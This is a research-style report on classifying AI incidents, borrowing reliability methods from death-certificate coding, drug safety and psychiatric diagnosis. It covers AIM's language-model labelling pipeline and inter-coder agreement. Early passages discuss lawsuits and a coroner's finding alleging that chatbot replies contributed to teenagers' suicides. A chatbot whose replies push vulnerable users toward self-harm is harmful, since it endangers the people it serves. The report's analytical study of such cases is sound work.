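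OpenAI's last point is about responsibility and does not affect the question of cause. Someone can misuse a product and still die because of what it did. The point about earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant to cause, but it does not rule out ChatGPT. Under WHO's COVID-19 guidelines, doctors should count a COVID-19 death "independently of preexisting conditions" that may have made the illness severe, and list those conditions in Part 2. A history of depression could similarly make someone more vulnerable to a chatbot's replies. WHO could set this rule because doctors already knew that the virus killed people by causing pneumonia. Nobody knows as much about how often, or in whom, conversations with a chatbot lead to suicide.

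Lawsuits do not always produce a finding. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Google in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son in Florida. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, which meant that the allegations, if true, could support a case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the allegations were true. An incident database would be wrong to record the settlement as proof that the chatbot caused the death or as a finding that it played no part.

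Coroners investigate how someone died without having to decide who is liable, so their conclusions may be more useful for classification. In 2022 an English coroner examined the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, who had seen large amounts of material about self-harm and depression on social media. He found that algorithms had selected some of the material without her requesting it, and that the material had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. He reached this conclusion about one person from records of what a recommendation system had shown her, and chat logs could support the same kind of inquiry for chatbots. "More than minimal" is also an easier test than whether she would have lived without the material.

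The methods from the earlier disputes would treat a suicide like Adam Raine's very differently. A time window would include it, since he had used ChatGPT shortly before he died, but would also include many unrelated deaths. If a third of a population uses a chatbot in any given week, and chatbots have no effect on suicide, about a third of the people who die by suicide will still have used one in their last week. The window works for a car with its driving system engaged, but it fails here because chatbot use is common and the alleged effect builds up over months.

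AIID's looser test would also include the case, because the lawsuit implicates ChatGPT and the definition covers alleged harm. This is reasonable for a database meant to preserve evidence, provided that nobody treats the total as a count of deaths caused by chatbots. Statistical excess could not settle this case. It might eventually show whether suicides rose among heavy users compared with similar people, but loneliness and depression may lead people both to chatbots and to suicide, so researchers would struggle to choose a fair comparison group.

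National mortality tables cannot show whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide. A coder records the death as intentional self-harm whatever a court later decides about the chatbot, just as the tables record a fatal overdose but not who sold the drug. Determining the chatbot's role in one person's death requires a review of the full conversations, medical history and other circumstances, and the answer will often be uncertain.

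### Degrees of certainty

Drug safety reviewers face much the same problem when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine that millions of others take safely. WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs WHO's drug monitoring work, give them six categories for judging whether the medicine caused the illness. The table summarizes these and adds a hypothetical AI case for each.

| Category | Main requirements | AI case that might fit |
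|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, a plausible response when the drug stops and, if necessary, a return when it restarts | A robot arm injures a worker, and engineers reproduce the same movement from its logs |
| Probable or likely | Reasonable timing, other explanations unlikely, reasonable response when the drug stops | A user's delusions fade after they stop using a chatbot, and no illness or drug is a likely explanation |
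| Possible | Reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could also explain it | Someone with severe depression dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable and other explanations are plausible | A driver crashes a week after last using driver assistance |
| Conditional or unclassified | The reviewer needs more data, or is still examining it | A court has ordered a company to hand over chat logs |
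| Unassessable or unclassifiable | Information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it | The logs no longer exist and witnesses disagree |

The categories would probably put most suicides after chatbot use under "possible", because reviewers cannot observe the effect of stopping use once the person has died, and they can seldom rule out other explanations. This may frustrate families who have strong evidence in the chat logs. A version for AI could give more weight to what the system told the person, since drug cases have no comparable record. Engineers can also run a partial test that medicine does not allow. They can give the same model the same conversation and check whether it produces the same replies, although this does not show how the replies affected the person.

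The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy in AIID uses two labels for certainty. Pittaras and McGregor explain in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* that annotators mark a classification as "known" if they are nearly certain it applies, or "potential" if their certainty is only above average. They label each classification separately, so one incident can have a known goal and a potential technical fault. They also link each classification to passages in the news reports and write down their reasons, so a later editor can check the judgement.

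In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The reports made it obvious that the system's goal was translation. Annotators had to combine the reports with expert knowledge and similar incidents to identify the fault, which they judged to be biased and limited training data. Across the first 41 incidents, annotators marked about 49% of classifications as known and 51% as potential. Without these labels, about half of the classifications would have appeared more certain than the annotators considered them.

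However, GMF's labels and the drug categories are used to grade different causal links. A drug reviewer asks whether the medicine caused the reaction, while a GMF annotator asks which technical fault caused the system's behaviour. In the Facebook case, the link between the translation and the arrest was fairly clear, but the technical fault was less so. The reverse is true of Adam Raine's death, where the logs may record exactly what ChatGPT wrote but its effect on him remains in dispute. A "known" fault in GMF therefore does not mean that the AI system is known to have caused the harm.

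The word "potential" is also confusing, because in GMF it describes an uncertain cause of something that may well have happened, whereas elsewhere "potential harm" usually means harm that has not happened. A researcher who filtered AIID for "potential" to find near misses could retrieve incidents that caused real injuries. "Probable cause" or "suspected cause" would be clearer. GMF also has no label for a cause that someone has considered and found unlikely.

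Pittaras and McGregor's method of using similar past incidents carries another risk. If annotators guess that limited training data caused one translation error, the next annotator may treat that guess as evidence about another error. The method's written reasons make this problem traceable, but a safer rule would let annotators rely only on past classifications marked "known".

### What news reports can establish

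The strongest objection to any field for causes in AIID is that news reports often don't establish what caused a harm. A reporter may know that someone used a chatbot and later died, but have seen only the messages the family's lawyer released. An editor who assigns a cause on that basis may be repeating one side's case. Paeth and colleagues accept much of this and add that mandatory reporting would not solve the problem, because developers may lack the evidence too.

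They separate information that an editor lacks from information that nobody can obtain, and the last two drug categories make nearly the same distinction. A later editor should return to a "conditional" case when a court releases the logs, but has nothing more to wait for in an "unassessable" one. Gomez and colleagues' framework lacks such options. They discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already had some knowledge of toxicology. That may be right for a decision about an urgent international response, but a database should keep such a case open because the accused's devices might later show what answers an AI system gave.

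The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid a yes-or-no field for causation, but it doesn't justify leaving causation out. If the field is missing, readers will infer that the AI system caused the harm because the case is in the database. AIID could instead record the system's contribution as certain, probable, possible, unlikely, awaiting evidence or unassessable, and say who made that judgement, such as a court or a coroner. Harm status would remain separate, so a suicide would count as a realized harm even if the chatbot's role was only "possible".

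Editors would probably choose "possible" very often, as drug reviewers do when the patient was already ill. A table that listed most chatbot deaths as "possible" would disappoint anyone looking for a single number, but it would show researchers which cases might be reclassified after a review of logs or a coroner's inquiry. It would also keep a lawsuit's allegations out of the count of established deaths until someone had tested them.

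## Do coders of diseases and deaths agree?

A scale from "certain" to "unassessable" is useful only if two editors who read the same reports would usually pick the same point on it. To measure this inter-coder agreement, two or more people code the same cases separately, and a researcher compares the results. Statistics offices have tested the coding of deaths this way for decades, and psychiatrists have done the same with diagnoses. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which the coders agree, but it can be badly misleading.

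### Why percentages mislead

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, had two annotators label 300 records of how companies and authorities responded to AI incidents. One label, for protections against conflicts of interest, was rare:

| | Annotator 2 applied it | Annotator 2 did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 applied it | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Annotator 1 did not | 7 | 290 | 297 |
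| Total | 8 | 292 | 300 |

The annotators agreed on 291 of the 300 records, or 97%, but on 290 of those, neither applied the label. They disagreed about nine of the ten records to which at least one of them applied it.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

*κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)*

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each applied the label as often as before, but to records picked at random. Annotator 1 applied it to 1% of the records and annotator 2 to 2.67%. By chance, both would apply it to 0.01 × 0.0267, or about 0.03% of records, and both would leave it off 0.99 × 0.9733, or about 96.36%. Pₑ is therefore 0.9639, and:

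*κ = (0.97 − 0.9639) / (1 − 0.9639) = 0.17*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. These annotators got about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Rare labels can have a high kappa. Both annotators applied a label for environmental measures to the same ten records and no others, which gives a kappa of 1. They agreed on 95% of records about a label for action by regulators, but kappa was still 0.83 because they had both applied it 43 times.

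With a rare label, though, a single record can change kappa substantially. If annotator 2 had applied the conflict-of-interest label to one of the two records that only annotator 1 labeled that way, kappa would have risen from 0.17 to 0.32. Anyone reporting kappa for a rare category should therefore also give the counts, and preferably collect more examples first. This matters for incident databases because their rare categories are likely to include the worst harms.

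Correcting for chance agreement makes little difference when there are thousands of categories and none accounts for a large share of cases. In *Reliability of causes-of-death statistics*, Grippo, Grande and colleagues (2015) left kappa out of their evaluation of Italian coders partly for this reason. With about 10,000 ICD codes to choose from, two coders would almost never pick the same one by chance, so kappa would be close to the simple percentage of agreement.

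### Krippendorff's alpha and the verbal grades

Kappa in its original form compares two coders who have both coded every case. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement instead:

*α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ*

Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. For the conflict-of-interest label, alpha also comes to 0.17. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of coders and with gaps in the data, which would suit a database whose editors each code only some of the records. It can also give more weight to larger disagreements. On a severity scale, a disagreement between "no harm" and "death" would lower alpha more than one between "serious injury" and "death". Krippendorff advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, and to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between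 0.667 and 0.8.

Researchers often translate kappa into words. The most popular scale for this comes from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called its divisions arbitrary. The organizers of the field trials for DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, used a more generous scale.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | DSM-5 field trials |
|---|---|---|
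| Below 0.20 | Slight (poor if below 0) | Unacceptable |
| 0.20 to 0.39 | Fair | Questionable |
| 0.40 to 0.59 | Moderate | Good |
| 0.60 to 0.79 | Substantial | Very good |
| 0.80 and above | Almost perfect | Excellent |

Landis and Koch's boundaries are slightly higher, at 0.21, 0.41 and so on. A kappa of 0.45 is "moderate" in one paper and "good" in another. Neither scale accounts for how many categories the coders had, how common each one was, or how serious a mistake would be. Agreement that is adequate for a chart of broad trends may be far too low for deciding which company must report an incident.

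### The same certificates coded twice

ICD-10 codes get more specific with each character. Codes beginning with I belong to the chapter on circulatory diseases, I25 means chronic ischaemic heart disease (caused by a poor blood supply to the heart), and I25.5 means ischaemic cardiomyopathy, a weakening of the heart muscle. Two coders can therefore choose the same chapter but different codes within it.

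In 2007 the Dutch statistics office had four coders separately recode 10,833 death certificates from May 2005. Grippo and colleagues report that pairs of coders agreed on an average of 87% of four-character codes. All four coders agreed on only 78% of the certificates. A study with two coders can therefore show higher agreement than one with four, even if the coders are equally good.

German studies found much lower agreement. In *Reliability of coding causes of death with ICD-10 in Germany*, Winkler, Ott and Becher (2009) took 372 death certificates already coded by one state's statistics office and had a professional coding office in another state code them again. The two offices chose the same four-character code for fewer than half of them. *Comparison of ICD coding between mortality statistics and study-intern retrospective re-coding* compares the official German codes for 406 deaths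 with a research team's codes and reports somewhat higher agreement. In all three studies, agreement rose as the categories became broader.

| Comparison | Deaths | Most detailed code | Three-character code | Chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of Dutch coders | 10,833 | 87% | 89% | 94% |
| Two German offices | 372 | 46% | 56% | 78% |
| German official codes and researchers' codes | 406 | 54% | 64% | 82% |

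Coders agree more often when categories are broader, even if they read death certificates no more carefully, so an agreement percentage means little unless the researcher says how detailed the codes were. A statistics office can collect detailed codes but publish only at the level of detail that its coders can reproduce.

The Dutch coders also recoded their own earlier work and matched it 88–90% of the time on three- and four-character codes. They disagreed with themselves about as often as with each other, so personal habits explain little of the disagreement. Much of it probably came from certificates that a careful coder could read in two ways under the rules.

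A death certificate from Winkler and colleagues' study shows how this happens. The doctor gave pneumonia as the immediate cause of death, a stroke and heart failure as the causes of the pneumonia, and ischaemic cardiomyopathy as the underlying disease. One office chose the cardiomyopathy and the other chose the stroke. The right choice depends on whether a diseased heart could have caused this stroke. Winkler and colleagues could not tell from the certificate which office was right.

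Some diseases are easier to code than others. Agreement in the Dutch study was above 90% for cancers and heart attacks but below 70% for diabetes and kidney failure. In a Taiwanese study that Grippo and colleagues describe, an expert recoded 5,621 certificates. Kappa was 0.97 for injuries and poisonings but 0.74 for diseases related to high blood pressure. Chronic diseases tend to appear on old people's certificates alongside several other conditions, any of which might have started the chain of events that led to death.

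National totals can be more reliable than the individual codes behind them. The two German offices assigned 153 and 158 deaths to circulatory diseases, but only 126 deaths were in both groups. The errors in each direction roughly cancelled out, as they did in England's two counts of COVID-19 deaths. *Nationwide individual record linkage study showed poor agreement of causes of death* (2014) reports a similar pattern for 86,987 Dutch deaths when researchers compared death certificates with hospital diagnoses from the last two years of life.

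But errors do not always cancel out. One German office counted 128 cancer deaths and the other 117, because the first coded 18 deaths as cancer that the second did not, and the second coded seven that the first did not. Someone comparing cancer rates between the two states could have mistaken this difference in coding for a difference in health.

### Causes of death from interviews

In many poor countries, most people die without a doctor to certify the cause. Researchers then use a verbal autopsy. A trained interviewer asks the family about the person's symptoms, and a physician or a computer program infers the cause from the answers.

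*How Much Does a Verbal Autopsy Based Mortality Surveillance System Cost* (Joshi, Praveen and colleagues, 2015) describes a project covering 45 villages in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In its first year, two physicians separately read each verbal autopsy interview. They chose the same ICD chapter for 1,255 of 1,329 deaths, or 94%, with a kappa of 0.93. The project then dropped the second physician, which halved the cost of assigning causes from 250 to 125 rupees per death.

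The saving was reasonable for a project that needed only broad death rates. But a heart attack and a stroke are in the same ICD chapter, so the test doesn't show whether the physicians could tell them apart. In Bangladesh, physicians chose among three-character categories. According to *Causes of Death of Adults and Elderly and Healthcare-seeking before Death*, the first and second reviewers agreed on only 59.3% of 2,396 adult deaths, and a third reviewer examined the other 975. The physicians and interviews also differed between the two projects, so finer categories may not explain the whole gap.

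*Verbal autopsy-based cause-specific mortality trends* (Herbst, Mafojane and Newell, 2011) compared the causes that physicians assigned to deaths in a rural part of South Africa with those from InterVA, a program that calculates the most probable causes from 106 facts about the person and their symptoms. When the causes were sorted into seven broad groups, such as HIV-related causes and injuries, the physicians and the program agreed on 79% of deaths, with a kappa of 0.68.

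| Age at death | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 61% | 0.43 |
| 5–14 | 76% | 0.68 |
| 15–49 | 86% | 0.71 |
| 50–64 | 77% | 0.68 |
| 65 and over | 68% | 0.50 |

Between ages 15 and 49, agreement was ten percentage points higher than among older children, but kappa was almost the same. InterVA attributed about two-thirds of deaths in this age group to HIV, so two coders who often guessed HIV would have agreed on many of them by chance. The low kappa for children under five is a more serious problem. Many fatal childhood illnesses involve fever and breathing trouble, so the interviews may have given the physicians and the program little information for telling the causes apart.

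Herbst and colleagues concluded that the physicians' results would have led them to the same findings about mortality trends. This is plausible for a population in which HIV caused half of all deaths, but the table gives little support for using the program to decide why a particular child died.

### Errors by doctors and errors by coders

A published cause of death can be wrong because the doctor misjudged the case or because the coder misapplied the rules. Recoding the certificates checks only the coder's work. To check the doctor's judgment, a researcher has to go back to the patient's medical records.

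*Systematic review of statistics on causes of deaths in hospitals* (Rampatige, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2014) found 29 studies that did this. In those that used three-character codes, the recorded cause was wrong for between 25% and 62% of deaths. The studies used different methods and many described them poorly, so the range is only a rough guide to how often hospitals get the cause wrong.

One of the studies reviewed 602 deaths in Colombo, Sri Lanka. The official records attributed 94 deaths to diabetes and the reviewers attributed 62, but only 34 deaths were in both groups. The reviewers attributed 22 of the 94 official diabetes deaths to ischaemic heart disease. The official figures overstated diabetes deaths by half and understated deaths from ischaemic heart disease by 30%. These errors mostly ran in one direction, so they would not cancel out in a larger sample.

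A misclassification matrix, a table showing which causes of death doctors mistake for which others, can help correct such errors. Researchers used one to adjust Thailand's national figures for 2005, and their estimates of deaths from HIV/AIDS and ischaemic heart disease were three to four times the registered numbers. The method works only if the reviewed deaths are typical of the rest and the reviewers are right about the causes.

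Only three of the 29 studies checked whether coders had assigned the correct ICD code. In the others, coders rather than doctors may have made some of the errors. *Certification and coding of two underlying causes of death in The Netherlands* describes a better way to separate the two. Researchers sent identical case histories to doctors in several European countries, who filled in death certificates. Each country's coding office then coded its doctors' certificates, and so did a WHO reference centre. Differences between what two countries' doctors wrote about the same patient arose in certification, while differences between a national office and the WHO centre over the same certificate arose in coding. The proportion of cases in which the expected disease was identified ranged from 60% to 92% for chronic lung disease and from 80% to 94% for cancer.

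Some death certificates give a coder almost no information about the cause of death. *Completing Death Certificates in Hospital Setting* examined the paperwork for 517 deaths in three Dutch hospitals. In 55 cases (11%), the doctor gave a cause such as "no breathing", which applies to every death. Only 4.5% of cases met every requirement, but the cause was wrong less often than this suggests, because the requirements also covered the legal forms and even the envelope.

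The distinction matters for AI databases because their editors, like coders, work from other people's reports. Two editors may agree on how to classify an incident even though the news article they read misreports what the AI system did.

### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement between coders tests reliability, or whether coding gives the same result again, but it does not establish that the result is right, which is validity. If a doctor mistakenly writes "pneumonia" on a death certificate, every competent coder will assign the code for pneumonia, and agreement will be 100%.

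For deaths, an autopsy is usually the best available test of validity. Mieno and colleagues compared the death certificates of 450 patients in Tokyo with the conclusions of two pathologists, who had the autopsy findings and the clinical records. The three-character codes from the certificates matched the pathologists' conclusions for only 48% of patients. Agreement rose to 59% with the broader groups Japan uses for its statistics, and to 70% with the broadest groups.

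Accuracy varied widely between diseases. The exact code was right on 81% of certificates that gave cancer as the underlying cause, 55% of those that gave heart disease and 9% of those that gave pneumonia. Doctors had attributed 57 deaths to pneumonia and the pathologists attributed 22, but they agreed on only ten. Pneumonia is often the last illness of someone who is dying of something else, and a doctor who has just been treating it may record it as the cause.

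Autopsies are an imperfect test of death certificates. They are expensive, and the people who have them are not typical of everyone who dies. Only about a third of the people who died at the Tokyo hospital had one. If doctors asked for autopsies mainly when they were unsure of the cause of death, the results would make certificates look less accurate than they are. The second pathologist also checked the first one's conclusions instead of reaching his own independently, so we don't know how often two pathologists working separately would have agreed.

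Researchers can test verbal autopsies in a similar way by using deaths whose cause a hospital has established. In *Performance of physician-certified verbal autopsies*, physicians read interviews about such deaths and filled in certificates. The researchers then tried giving credit if the true cause appeared anywhere on the certificate, not just as the underlying cause. For adults, this improved the physicians' score by only 2.1%, or by 4.5% if they had also read what the family remembered about the patient's medical care. So when the physicians were wrong, the true cause was usually missing from the certificate, and better rules for selecting the underlying cause would rarely have helped.

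### Psychiatric diagnoses

No autopsy or blood test can confirm most psychiatric diagnoses, so psychiatrists depend more heavily on agreement between clinicians. Darrel Regier and colleagues reported in 2013 on the DSM-5 field trials, held at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart. The trials produced usable results for 23 diagnoses.

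Kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder. It was 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depressive disorder and 0.20 for generalized anxiety disorder. The result for depression was particularly awkward because depression is one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry. In 2012, several of the organizers had written that a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 would be "acceptable", but they called that range "questionable" when the results appeared.

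WHO's trials of the ICD-11 guidelines for mental disorders found higher agreement than the DSM-5 trials. Geoffrey Reed and colleagues reported in 2018 that, among 1,806 patients in 13 countries, kappa ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting form of depression, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder. These higher figures do not show that the ICD-11 guidelines are better, because the trials' design removed two sources of disagreement. Two clinicians sat in on the same interview and then made separate diagnoses. In the DSM-5 trials, the clinicians held separate interviews, so a patient might describe their symptoms differently the second time, or the second clinician might ask about something that the first had missed.

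The shared interview tests whether clinicians apply the definitions alike when they have the same information, while separate interviews come closer to what happens when a patient sees a new doctor. An AI database could test its categories in both ways, by giving two editors the same set of articles and by asking them to research the same incident separately. The second test would probably find lower agreement, but it would better show how much the database's classifications depend on who compiled it.

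### What training and written rules changed

Grippo and colleagues followed six recruits at Italy's statistics office, who had degrees in subjects such as mathematics and biology but were new to coding deaths. The recruits had 11 days of lessons on the ICD's coding rules, then several months of supervised practice. Each coded the same 4,050 certificates, which the office's software had rejected as too difficult or unclear. They met senior coders regularly to discuss doubtful cases, and their agreement with the codes senior coders had already assigned rose to 78.4%.

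That is a good result for difficult certificates. But the study had no group that practised without supervision, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the teaching. Grippo and colleagues also treated the senior coders' answers as correct. If the senior coders shared a bad habit, a recruit who learned it would have scored higher.

Experienced coders can disagree even when they follow the same rules. The professional coders in the German offices all followed the WHO rules, but they chose the same three-character code for only 56% of deaths. A 1989 study of seven German coders using the previous revision, ICD-9, found 68% agreement on three-character codes. Winkler and colleagues concluded that ICD-10 had not improved reliability, and they found no sign that coders were getting better as they became used to it. The two studies used different samples, so the lower figure does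 not prove that ICD-10 made agreement worse.

More specific rules can reduce disagreement. The American ACME software uses decision tables that list which conditions can cause which others, and European statistics offices have adopted similar tables. With such a table, every office would agree on whether cardiomyopathy can lead to a stroke. The tables do not cover everything, and Grippo and colleagues mention complications of surgery as one gap.

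Software that applies the tables always codes the same certificate the same way, but the result may not be what the doctor intended. When the Netherlands replaced manual coding with a program called Iris, the number of deaths attributed to dementia rose by 18%, which could easily have been mistaken for a real increase in the disease. Harteloh and Boukema, in *The role of dementia as cause of death*, sent questionnaires to 690 doctors who had mentioned dementia on a certificate, asking what part they thought it had played in the death. They concluded that the program's results were suitable for comparing countries, but that anyone interpreting the trend within the Netherlands should also consider the doctors' judgement.

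## Do coders of AI incidents agree?

AIM is the only one of the three event databases that labels every entry as an incident or a hazard. Language models assign the label, and nobody seems to have published a test of how well they do it. Researchers have measured agreement on other facts about AI incidents, such as the type of harm and who suffered it, and their results give some idea of what such a test would find.

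### How AIM labels an event

The OECD has used the same published procedure since November 2024:

1. Event Registry supplies groups of articles about events that involve AI.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard. A larger model, GPT-4o, then labels each remaining event an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
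3. The models repeat this process for every article about the event, using the article's text instead of the summary. The event takes the most common label among its articles, so two hazard articles outweigh one incident article. If no article counts as either, AIM drops the event.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, reads three articles from different outlets and writes the title, summary, type of harm, severity and most other fields.
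5. The same model compares the event with the ten most similar entries already in AIM and decides whether they belong together.

AIM analyses about 1,000 events a day in this way. The OECD says in one place that AIM keeps around 10 of them and in another that it keeps 30, but on either figure the models reject at least 97%. The larger model never receives the events that the small one removes, so nobody can find wrongly removed events by checking the published entries.

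AIM collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD chose this period to capture the peak of press coverage and warns that the models will probably treat later articles as a separate event. Suppose a delivery robot knocks over an elderly man and the first reports say he was unhurt. AIM labels the event a hazard. If he dies of a head injury ten days later, the original entry is still labelled a hazard, and the news of his death probably becomes a second entry.

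The OECD's description of the method had the same wording in September 2025 and December 2026, but the labelling seems to have changed. Every entry includes a model's explanation of its label. In early June 2026, the alternatives to an incident or a hazard in these explanations were "Unrelated" and "Complementary Information", which covers updates on past events and responses to them. By late November, the alternatives also included "Beneficial Use", for AI that protects people from some other harm. The published method mentions neither "Complementary Information" nor "Beneficial Use".

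The new class addresses the problem of beneficial uses of AI being labelled as incidents or hazards. In June the OECD's monitor labelled a retinal implant an incident after the implant restored some sight to a blind patient in China. According to the explanation, "the harm here is positive" but still counts as an effect on health. The monitor also labelled a South Korean province's flood sensors a hazard because they "could plausibly lead to preventing incidents".

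Some labels from late November are doubtful too. The OECD's monitor classifies a Delhi court order restricting shops' use of facial recognition as an incident. According to the monitor's explanation, the technology had caused "harm or risk of harm", but risk without harm counts as a hazard. Another listed incident concerns an entrance exam in Busan, South Korea, where staff found two banned electronic devices, but the entry's summary does not report that anyone had used AI to cheat. Estimating an error rate would require a proper sample, not just these few examples.

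### Votes and evidence

A vote across articles can override a report of an injury that no other article contradicts. Suppose three newspapers report early that a driverless taxi mounted a pavement, and a fourth learns from a hospital that a pedestrian was hurt. The event would probably be classified as a hazard by three votes to one, although the first three reporters just knew less. A coder reading a death certificate does not discount a hip fracture because only one line mentions it.

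An evidence-based rule would set the harm status to "occurred" once a credible source established that someone was hurt, and change it only if better evidence showed the source was wrong.

Voting across articles can reduce random mistakes. If a model labels each article correctly 80% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, the majority label from three articles will be right about 90% of the time. But newspapers often print the same agency report, and the same models label every article using the same instructions, so a mistake on one article is likely to recur on others. The OECD gives no rule for a tie, such as when one article about an event is labeled an incident and another a hazard.

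Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, had a language model apply a rule to evidence instead. They needed to remove hazards from AIM's entries to compare AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. The model kept an event only if its summary reported harm that had occurred and AI played a part in causing it. The model also had to quote the words that supported each decision, so that a person could check the decision quickly. AIM's explanations give reasons but seldom quote the articles.

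The model used for this screen read only a summary, so it would miss an injury that appeared only in the articles. Allmendinger and colleagues ended up with 6,129 incidents from AIM. They had also merged duplicate entries, so subtracting 6,129 from AIM's total would not give the number of events that failed the screen.

### Agreement on other labels

Allmendinger and colleagues also tested how consistently models and people coded the incidents that remained. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agreement on incidents involving children. *RiskNet* (2026) presents a dataset that software compiled from news reports, and *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers faults in services that run AI models. The table compares their results with those of MIT's AI Incident Tracker and of Popchanovska and colleagues, whose labels describe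 how companies and authorities responded to incidents.

| Study | Cases | Coders compared | What they coded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 | Two people | Category of harm | α = 0.73 |
| | | | How the system or its use failed | α = 0.67 |
| | | | Whether harm was unconfirmed | κ = 0.58 |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | 300 | Two annotators | All responses to an incident | Identical for 27% of records |
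| MIT | 10 | Two people | Severity of harm | Weighted κ = 0.31 |
| | | | Risk level under the EU AI Act | Weighted κ = 0.56 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 100 | A model and a person | All labels together | κ = 0.92 |
| | About 900 | Two models | Type of risk | κ = 0.88–0.90 |
| | | | Who suffered the harm | κ = 0.76–0.83 |
| | | | Where the harm arose | κ = 0.73–0.80 |
| | | | Who provided the system | κ = 0.86–0.92 |
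| | | | Who deployed it | κ = 0.66–0.84 |
| *RiskNet* | 2,000 | Software and reference labels | Whether a news item concerns an AI risk | Precision 95.5%, recall 97.2% |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | 31 | Original labels and a second labelling | Cause of a fault | κ = 0.89 |

The coders had different numbers of categories and different material to read, so the rows are not a ranking. None of these studies tested whether coders could tell an OECD incident from an OECD hazard.

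### Where people disagree

Jiao and colleagues come closest to testing that label. They collected 1,331 incidents, 1,143 of them from AIM, and two team members coded each one separately before settling their differences. They measured agreement on a random sample of 150. When the coders could not confirm from a report that harm had fully occurred, they marked the record as a plausible worst case. Kappa for this mark was only 0.58. If half of the records carried it, the coders would have disagreed on 21% of the sample, or roughly 31 records.

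One example in the codebook suggests why agreement is difficult. The codebook defines physical harm as "direct bodily harm, injury, or loss of life", but one of its examples is a Waymo robotaxi that failed to stop for a school bus and endangered children. Coders could therefore disagree about whether a near miss counts as physical harm, depending on whether they follow the definition or the example.

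Clear rules can settle other cases. An AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues code this as a loss of freedom rather than physical harm because the student had no bodily injury. Another team might reasonably choose psychological harm, but coders who know the rule should agree.

The coders agreed less about how a system failed than about what harm it did. They found it particularly hard to distinguish improper from malicious use. Their alpha for failures, 0.67, only just reaches Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional. This fits the earlier evidence that news reports describe harms better than causes.

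Agreement also falls when coders can give one record several labels. Popchanovska and colleagues' annotators could choose from 32 types of response, and they chose exactly the same set for 81 of 300 records (27%). This is compatible with the 97% agreement on a single label described earlier, because disagreements add up across labels. If coders agreed on each of 32 labels 96% of the time, and their disagreements were unrelated, they would choose identical sets for only 27% of records. A database should therefore report agreement both for each field and for the whole record, since a researcher who filters by several fields will be affected by errors in all of them.

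Severity may be even harder to agree on. In MIT's pilot study, two people with backgrounds in AI research used the same instructions as the tracker's models to rate the severity of ten types of harm in each of ten incidents from AIID. MIT used a weighted kappa that squares the distance between ratings, so a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. Even with this allowance for near agreement, kappa was 0.31. The sample is very small, but the result should concern regulators because the EU and the OECD both use severity to define a serious incident.

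### When two models agree

Language models produced some of the highest agreement figures in the table. Allmendinger and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 code all 9,001 incidents in their study and a smaller Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, separately code a tenth of them. The high agreement shows that the instructions were clear enough for both models to apply in much the same way, but it is much weaker evidence that the labels were right.

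Suppose two models each label 100 events as incidents or hazards and get 20 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 68 events: 64 that both get right and four that both get wrong. If they make the same mistakes, they will agree on all 100 and kappa will be 1, but 20 labels will still be wrong. So the more alike two models are, the weaker their agreement is as evidence of accuracy. Opus and Sonnet come from the same company, which probably trained them on much of the same material, and they worked from the same codebook.

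Choosing models from different companies does not solve the problem if they share instructions. MIT asked eight models to assign incidents to the risk levels of the EU AI Act. With the original instructions, four of the models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed with the human reviewers' joint answers less often than chance would predict. MIT then added five clarifications to the instructions, which reduced the errors. The comparison covered ten incidents, which is too few to measure how bad the original instructions were.

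People can share mistakes too, as Italy's recruits might have if they picked up a bad habit from the senior coders. Still, a person who has not seen the model's answers is a better check than a second model. Allmendinger and colleagues' kappa of 0.92 between Opus and a human coder is therefore more persuasive than the agreement between Opus and Sonnet. But that kappa combines all the labels, so it could hide poor agreement on one of them, and there was no second human coder to show how far two people would have agreed.

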